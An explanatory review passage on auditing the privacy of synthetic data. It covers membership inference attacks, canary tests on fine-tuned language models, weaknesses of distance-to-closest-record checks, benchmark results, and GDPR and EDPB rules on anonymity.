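Guépin and colleagues ran both games for all 1,000 records of an Adult dataset, using Synthpop to generate the synthetic data. Of the records with an AUC above 0.8 in the fixed dataset, 94% scored 0.8 or below in the averaged game, so an auditor who used the averaged game with that threshold would have classed nearly all of them as low-risk. In a 2025 revision of the paper, this share ranged from 73% to 94% across two datasets and two generators. The revision also reports that one record's AUC ranged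 from about 0.5 to 0.8 across 15 datasets, while the averaged game gave it 0.62.

The disagreement is usually smaller than the 94% makes it look. Averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle, so few records stay above a high threshold. The figure also leaves out people whose risk the averaged game overstates. The two AUCs typically differed by 0.07, though the difference exceeded 0.1 for 15% of records and reached 0.26 for one. In a random sample of 500 records, the mean AUC was 0.60 in both games. The averaged game therefore gets the overall level of risk about right but is unreliable for individuals, which is a serious fault in a test meant to find the people most at risk.

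The averaged game also understates what an attacker could do with knowledge of the dataset. Guépin and colleagues gave one attacker exact knowledge of the private dataset, apart from whether the target was in it. For the same 500 random records, the mean AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.79 in the fixed dataset, but only to 0.64 in the averaged game. These records mostly belonged to ordinary people rather than outliers, so they had seemed safe in good part because the attacker didn't know who else was in the data.

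*Achilles' Heels* reports AUCs from the averaged game and calculates the scores on the full census and Adult files before drawing samples of 1,000. Someone isolated among 570,000 people is at least as isolated in any sample of them, so these targets are outliers in every sample that includes them. The procedure cannot find people who are unusual only in a particular sample. For a real release, the data holder should score the exact dataset it used and keep that dataset fixed during the attack, as Yao and colleagues did.

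A record's score depends on the other records in the dataset, which also complicates the obvious defence of deleting the highest-scoring records before fitting the generator. Each deletion may remove a near neighbour of another record and raise that record's score. Research on classifiers has found that removing the most vulnerable records makes others more vulnerable, and Meeus and colleagues left open whether the same happens with synthetic data.

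### Planted texts in synthetic writing

Isolation predicts risk much less well when the synthetic data is text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles and then prompted it to write new ones. They made texts called "canaries" for the audit and added each to the training data with probability one half, to see which ones an attacker could detect.

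The researchers compared an attacker who can read the fine-tuned model's probabilities with one who sees only the synthetic text. The second attacker counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how probable the canary is. The attacker then divides this estimate by the average estimate from four reference models, each trained on the same real texts and a known half of the canaries. A real attacker would normally have far less information.

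Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Auditors usually plant texts with high perplexity, because a model can't predict them from general patterns and has to memorise them. When Meeus and colleagues planted such texts 12 times each among the film reviews, the attacker with access to the model reached an AUC of 0.999, but the attacker with only synthetic reviews reached 0.62. With ordinary reviews as canaries, the AUC fell to 0.911 for the attacker with model access and rose to 0.741 for the other. As the researchers raised perplexity towards that of random words, detection from the model kept improving, but detection from synthetic text eventually fell to the level of random guessing.

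The model had memorised the strange texts, but a prompt for a film review did not lead it to write anything like them. A Bayesian network samples from a distribution fitted to the whole table. A record that makes up a thousandth of the data has roughly a thousandth of the influence on the output, however unusual it is, and an unusual record has no similar records to mask its effect. An unusual row therefore tends to leave a visible trace in the synthetic data, while an unusual text may not, even when the model has memorised it.

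For audits of synthetic text, Meeus and colleagues propose canaries that begin like ordinary text and end strangely. The opening resembles something the model would write anyway, and the ending forces the model to memorise the canary. With overall perplexity held constant, film-review canaries with 30 ordinary words out of 50 gave an AUC of 0.760, against 0.673 for canaries with no ordinary opening and 0.741 for entirely ordinary ones. The small advantage over entirely ordinary canaries could be due to chance. For news articles, a 20-word opening gave the best AUC, 0.716, but a 10-word opening did worse than none. At a false positive rate of 1%, the mixed canaries were not the easiest to detect in either dataset. The evidence that a canary must resemble the requested text is stronger than the evidence for combining an ordinary opening with a strange ending.

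An auditor can also measure vulnerability first and then look for its causes. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) defines a text's vulnerability as its mean attack score when it was in the training data minus its mean score when it was not. The audit then compares vulnerability with the text's length, rare words, duplicates and distance from other texts.

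The traces that Meeus and colleagues detected were faint. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data for an attack on the synthetic text to work as well as an attack on the model itself. Even then, the model hardly ever copied the canary. On average, 29.6 of the word pairs in a 50-word canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews when the canary was in the training data, compared with 28.0 when it was not. Eight-word sequences from the canary almost never appeared in either case, so the signal lies in partial matches, as it does with counting queries.

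## Whether synthetic data can be called private: similarity checks, attacks and the law

Attacking a single record can take hours, so companies and researchers who want to call a synthetic dataset private usually rely on a quicker check. They measure how close the synthetic records are to the real records used to train the generator. If the synthetic records are no closer to the training records than real records not used in training are, they conclude that the generator has learned general patterns rather than individual records.

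### The distance check and the case for it

The most popular measure is the distance to closest record (DCR), the distance from a synthetic record to the most similar record in the fitting data. A short distance proves little by itself, since ordinary people resemble one another. The data holder therefore keeps back a holdout set of real records and measures how far those lie from the fitting data. In the usual version, as Yao and colleagues describe it, a synthetic dataset passes if

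5th percentile of the synthetic records' DCR ≥ 5th percentile of the holdout records' DCR

Companies often add two more tests. One checks that the synthetic records contain no more exact copies of the fitting data than the holdout set does. The other divides each record's distance to its nearest neighbour by its distance to the second nearest, which should detect synthetic records that are close to one isolated person.

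Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, argue for such checks. Their version splits the real data into equal halves, fits the generator to one half, and counts the share of synthetic records that lie closer to that half than to the other. If the share is near 50%, the synthetic records are as similar to people the generator never saw as to people in the fitting data, so a close match to a real person can be attributed to coincidence. The check needs only one fitted generator, no auxiliary data beyond the holdout set, and no knowledge of how the generator works. Of the seven generators tested, it flagged only Synthpop, whose records lay systematically too close to the fitting data. Platzer works for MOSTLY AI, which sells one of the generators that did well.

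The argument is weakest where it moves from the dataset as a whole to each person in it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 synthetic records are near-copies of real people, each with one value changed, and the other 960 fall evenly between the halves. The share closer to the fitting data is then (40 + 480)/1,000 = 52%, and chance alone would move it at least that far from 50% about one time in five. The percentile test can miss the near-copies too. A dataset of 1,000 records passes if fewer than about 50 of them lie closer to the fitting data than the holdout set's 5th percentile, so this one passes as long as fewer than about ten of the other 960 records lie that close. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a dataset of three slightly altered outliers and 70 copies of one average point passes all three tests.

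### What the check misses

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao and colleagues looked for such failures in ordinary use. They ran three generators on three datasets and attacked the 100 records with the highest vulnerability scores in each of the nine setups. In seven setups, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests. In the other two, which both used BayNet, 12% of the synthetic datasets failed for the census and 0.4% for the bank marketing data. Yet in most setups the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant share of the records, and above 0.8 for some. On the census, the attack worked just as well when the researchers counted only the synthetic datasets that had passed.

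The most exposed record, with an AUC of 0.94, belongs to the only person in the Adult file whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of CTGAN's synthetic datasets when the fitting data included this person, and in none when it didn't. An attacker who only looked for the value would have an AUC of 0.92 + 0.08/2 = 0.96, slightly better than the trained attack. All of these datasets passed the similarity checks, because country is one of 15 attributes and the synthetic records with the value weren't the closest to the target.

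In this experiment, nobody else could have been the source of the value. In reality, many Americans were born in the Netherlands, so an attacker would also need reason to think that no other Dutch-born person was in the data. That is plausible for the patients of a small clinic but not for a national survey.

Researchers also use the mean DCR to compare generators. Yao and colleagues found no relation between the mean DCR and the AUC for BayNet on Adult, but their comparison could hardly have revealed one. All of its points describe the same private dataset with at most one record changed, so the mean DCR barely varies, while the risk differs greatly from person to person.

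Their test on diffusion models, which generate records by gradually removing noise, is more informative. They fitted ten models each of TabDDPM, for single tables, and ClavaDDPM, for linked tables. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the DCR test. An attacker without access to the model still identified more than 5% of the members in most datasets, and more than 10% in some, with no false positives among 200 non-members. With access to the model, the attacker identified more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models and for over half of the ClavaDDPM models. (Two hundred non-members are too few to show that the false positive rate is below 1%.)

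If a larger mean distance meant better privacy, it should correlate negatively with attack success. For TabDDPM, the correlation was 0.47 for attacks without access to the model and 0.11 for attacks with it. For ClavaDDPM, it was 0.10 and −0.03. But ten models per generator are too few to show whether the mean distance is useful. A correlation of 0.47 among ten points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.85, so it can't be distinguished from zero, and the other three correlations are compatible with a moderately useful score. The evidence that the pass/fail test fails is much stronger than the evidence that the mean distance is useless.

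### Cheaper tests than shadow modelling

Even a data holder who accepts all this may not have enough data to run shadow modelling routinely. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) points out that *Achilles' Heels* used 75,000 records to evaluate attacks on datasets of 1,000. Few hospitals have enough records to set aside 74 for each one they publish.

ReMIA requires fitting the generator only twice and needs at most as much extra data as the generator uses. In the simplest version, the data holder splits the real data into halves A and B and fits the generator to each. The data holder then trains a classifier to distinguish synthetic records generated from A from those generated from B, and uses it to assign each real record to a half. The halves differ only in which people they contain, so if the classifier assigns real records to the correct half more often than chance, the synthetic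 data must contain traces of individuals.

The researchers compared the tests on up to 11 generators and three datasets. They counted a risk as detected when the score was above 0.5 in every repetition. Van Breugel and colleagues built the DOMIAS attack to detect overfitting.

| Test | Fittings needed | Risk detected |
|---|---|---|
| DCR | 1 | 3 of 33 pairs |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 22 of 33 pairs |
| ReMIA | 2 | 24 of 33 pairs |
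| Shadow modelling, typical record | 1,200 | 9 of 21 pairs |
| Shadow modelling, most isolated record | 1,200 | 19 of 21 pairs |

ReMIA's scores tracked attacks on a typical record fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For attacks on the most isolated record, the correlation was 0.17, which is not significantly different from zero. On the Adult data, for example, PrivBayes with ε = 1,000 scored 0.61 on ReMIA, while the attack on the isolated record reached 0.80. Scassola and colleagues describe ReMIA's sensitivity as comparable to that of state-of-the-art attacks, but this holds only for typical records. ReMIA is a much better quick check than DCR, but a data holder can't use it to determine whether the most unusual person is safe. All three researchers work for Aindo, and their comparison included a generator that the company sells.

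Their results also show that the outcome of a DCR test can depend heavily on the version used. Their version measures distances from the real records to the synthetic ones, and it clearly flagged BayNet on Adult, with a score of 0.76. The percentile version had passed every BayNet dataset that Yao and colleagues made from the same file. Saying that a dataset "passed the DCR test" therefore means little without specifying the version.

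Auditors can also save computation by attacking many records at once. In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines recommend that the auditor invent many records, add a random selection of them to the real data, fit the generator once, and test whether an attacker can tell which were added. The auditor must be able to alter the input data, and the method can miss attacks that repeated fitting would reveal. The researchers found successful attacks for every combination of dataset and generator they tried, often where open-source privacy metrics at their default settings rated the generator safe.

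### How newer generators fare

Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synth-MIA*, tested nine generators on 48 datasets. Their attackers did not know the generator, and each synthetic dataset received the score of the best attack on it. The mean AUC ranged from 0.536 for the differentially private PATE-GAN to 0.594 for REaLTabFormer, which is based on a language model. Newer generators that imitated the real data more faithfully usually leaked more.

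Some of the AUCs' excess over 0.5 comes from picking the best attack after seeing the results. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the best of ten independent attacks that only guess would have an average AUC of about 0.52, and higher on smaller datasets. The ranking of the generators is therefore more reliable than the AUCs. The averages also include both ordinary records and outliers, so a low figure doesn't rule out a few badly exposed people.

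In this benchmark, DCR had a correlation of only 0.225 with the best attack's AUC, but the unequal sizes of the training and reference sets weaken this evidence against DCR. The generators were trained on 80% of each dataset and the reference set held about 10%, whereas Platzer and Reutterer require a holdout set as large as the training data. The unequal sizes probably explain why all nine generators, including the differentially private one, averaged DCR scores of about 0.75, when a generator that leaks nothing should score 0.5.

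REaLTabFormer leaked the most even though its developers used distance to the closest record as a safeguard during training. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests why distance may be a poor safeguard for language models that generate tables. These models write each row as a string of characters and may copy a run of digits from the training data, but two rows that share such a run can still be far apart as numbers. The paper's attack instead counts the single-character edits between a real row and the nearest synthetic one. With TabPFN-v2, a model trained on tables, and 128 example rows from a baseball dataset, this attack separated members from non-members perfectly, while attacks based on numerical distance did not. GPT-4o-mini leaked relatively little.

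In the 2025 MIDST challenge, 71 participants competed to attack diffusion models trained on Czech bank transactions. In *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026) report the share of training records that the winners identified at a false positive rate of 10%, at which random guessing would also identify 10%.

| Attacker's access | Single table | Linked tables |
|---|---|---|
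| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic data and fitted model | 46% | 35% |

These results show a real leak, but not whether it is specific to diffusion models, because the challenge included no other type. Each record is a transaction rather than a person, and the full dataset has about a million transactions from 5,300 clients. An attacker might therefore combine evidence from several transactions by the same client, which the competition didn't test.

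### What privacy experts accept

The panel that Pilgram and colleagues convened agreed on ten recommendations after three rounds of voting. One advises against using a stand-alone similarity measure to report the privacy of synthetic data. A synthetic record that resembles many real people identifies none of them, and one that matches somebody's age and district may still be wrong about their illness. The panel preferred tests of what an attacker can infer about membership or a sensitive attribute.

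The panel attached conditions to testing for both membership and attribute inference. Evaluators should test membership inference only where learning that someone is in the data would tell the attacker something new. For attribute inference, they should compare the attacker's success on people in the data with success on people outside it, to discount general patterns. The panel did not agree on how much membership leakage is acceptable, and it rated a proposed threshold as uncertain. Pilgram and colleagues disclose in a presentation of the study that Pilgram's laboratory has a spin-off company that sells privacy assessments.

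Experts also disagree about differential privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that, properly applied, it can reduce the risks enough for synthetic data to count as anonymous. The panel considers ε an adequate measure only when it is close to zero, and otherwise wants the same tests as for any other synthetic data. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that real deployments tend to use an ε between 1 and 20. The panel's demand for tests is sensible, because at an ε of 20 the guarantee allows a true positive rate hundreds of millions of times the false positive rate.

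### How vendors and researchers support their claims

Commercial practice is far from these recommendations. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely only on similarity checks to show clients that their synthetic data is private. (Ganev co-authored *The DCR Delusion* and works for SAS, which also sells synthetic data software.) The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has gone further than many vendors, stating that synthesis makes any potential attack "virtually impossible" because the original records are no longer there. The doctorate example refutes this argument.

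Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) reviewed seven commercial tools in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They credited only one, from DataCebo, with a guarantee that users can quantify. Some vendors cite security certificates, but these cover how a company handles data rather than what its synthetic data reveals.

They also searched about 18,200 papers from three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025 for words about synthetic data, privacy and verification. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack. The search is crude. It counts "anonym" and "confidential" as privacy language, although many papers use such words in passing, and "epsilon" and "delta" as signs of a formal guarantee, although these symbols are common in mathematics. It is good evidence that verification is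 rare, but it does not reliably show how many papers make a privacy claim that needs verification. Zhao and colleagues propose that anyone who makes such a claim should name the attacker they have in mind, say which risks they have left out, and supply at least one piece of evidence, such as a value of ε or the result of an attack.

### The legal test of anonymity

Data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the definition of "anonymous" matters a great deal. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The law doesn't require zero risk. In 2014, European regulators divided the risk into three kinds: singling out a person in the data, linking records about the same person, and inferring something about a person.

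Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk with an attack. Differencing attacks test singling out by comparing a model's behaviour with and without a target record. Membership inference tests linking, because a successful attack links a known person's record to the training data. Attribute inference tests the third risk, and reconstruction of whole records is relevant to all three. The researchers treat a successful attack as evidence that a risk remains, but set no success rate at which data stop being anonymous. They also want regulators to assess the generator rather than a single dataset, since many products let customers generate as much data as they like.

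The UK Information Commissioner's Office requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote". It asks what a "motivated intruder", a competent person with appropriate resources, could do. In 2023 guidance quoted by Pilgram and colleagues, it says that synthetic data "does not inherently provide output privacy".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in 2024 that assessments of whether an AI model is anonymous should consider membership inference and other attacks. Its broader *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft in July, would replace the 2014 opinion. As the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows a court ruling that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically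 do. Consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft replaces the three-part test and adds an element on re-identification through inference, as PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) reports. If the final version keeps these changes, Ganev and De Cristofaro's matching of attacks to risks will need revision.

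### From a successful attack to "not anonymous"

Membership inference can reveal personal data even though it identifies nobody. The attacker already has the target's name and record, and learns only whether that record was in the fitting data. That is still personal data, because the term covers any information relating to an identified person. If a synthetic cancer dataset reveals that a named woman was in the registry, it has disclosed information about her, even though no row is hers. The objection that membership inference can't serve as a legal test because it identifies nobody is therefore right about singling out, but it doesn't rule out linking or inference.

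A stronger objection is that most of the attacks described above use the target's full record, which a real attacker might not have. Ward and colleagues give the example of an insurer that attacks a hospital's synthetic cancer data to find out whether an applicant is in it. An insurer with the applicant's full cancer record would have little left to discover, and a realistic one might know only age, district and occupation. Knowing less doesn't necessarily make the attack weaker. In a simulation by Pilgram and colleagues, one membership test found less leakage on average as the number of attributes used for matching increased. Still, an audit that uses the full record doesn't measure how likely the realistic insurer is to succeed.

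The attacker's confidence matters too. Without access to the model, the MIDST winners achieved a true positive rate of 25% at a false positive rate of 10%. At those rates, if half of the candidates are members, 71% of the people the attack marks as "in" are members. If one candidate in 100 is a member, only about 2.5% are. An insurer screening the general public would therefore be wrong about nearly everyone it marked as "in", but one targeting the Dutch-born patient of a small clinic could be almost certain.

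A successful attack therefore disproves the claim that synthetic data are anonymous by nature, but it doesn't show that every synthetic dataset is personal data. Under the EDPB's draft approach, a synthetic cancer dataset could be personal data for the insurer and anonymous for a student who knows none of the patients. A hospital that publishes the dataset online can't choose who reads it, so it has to consider what the best-informed reader could reasonably do.
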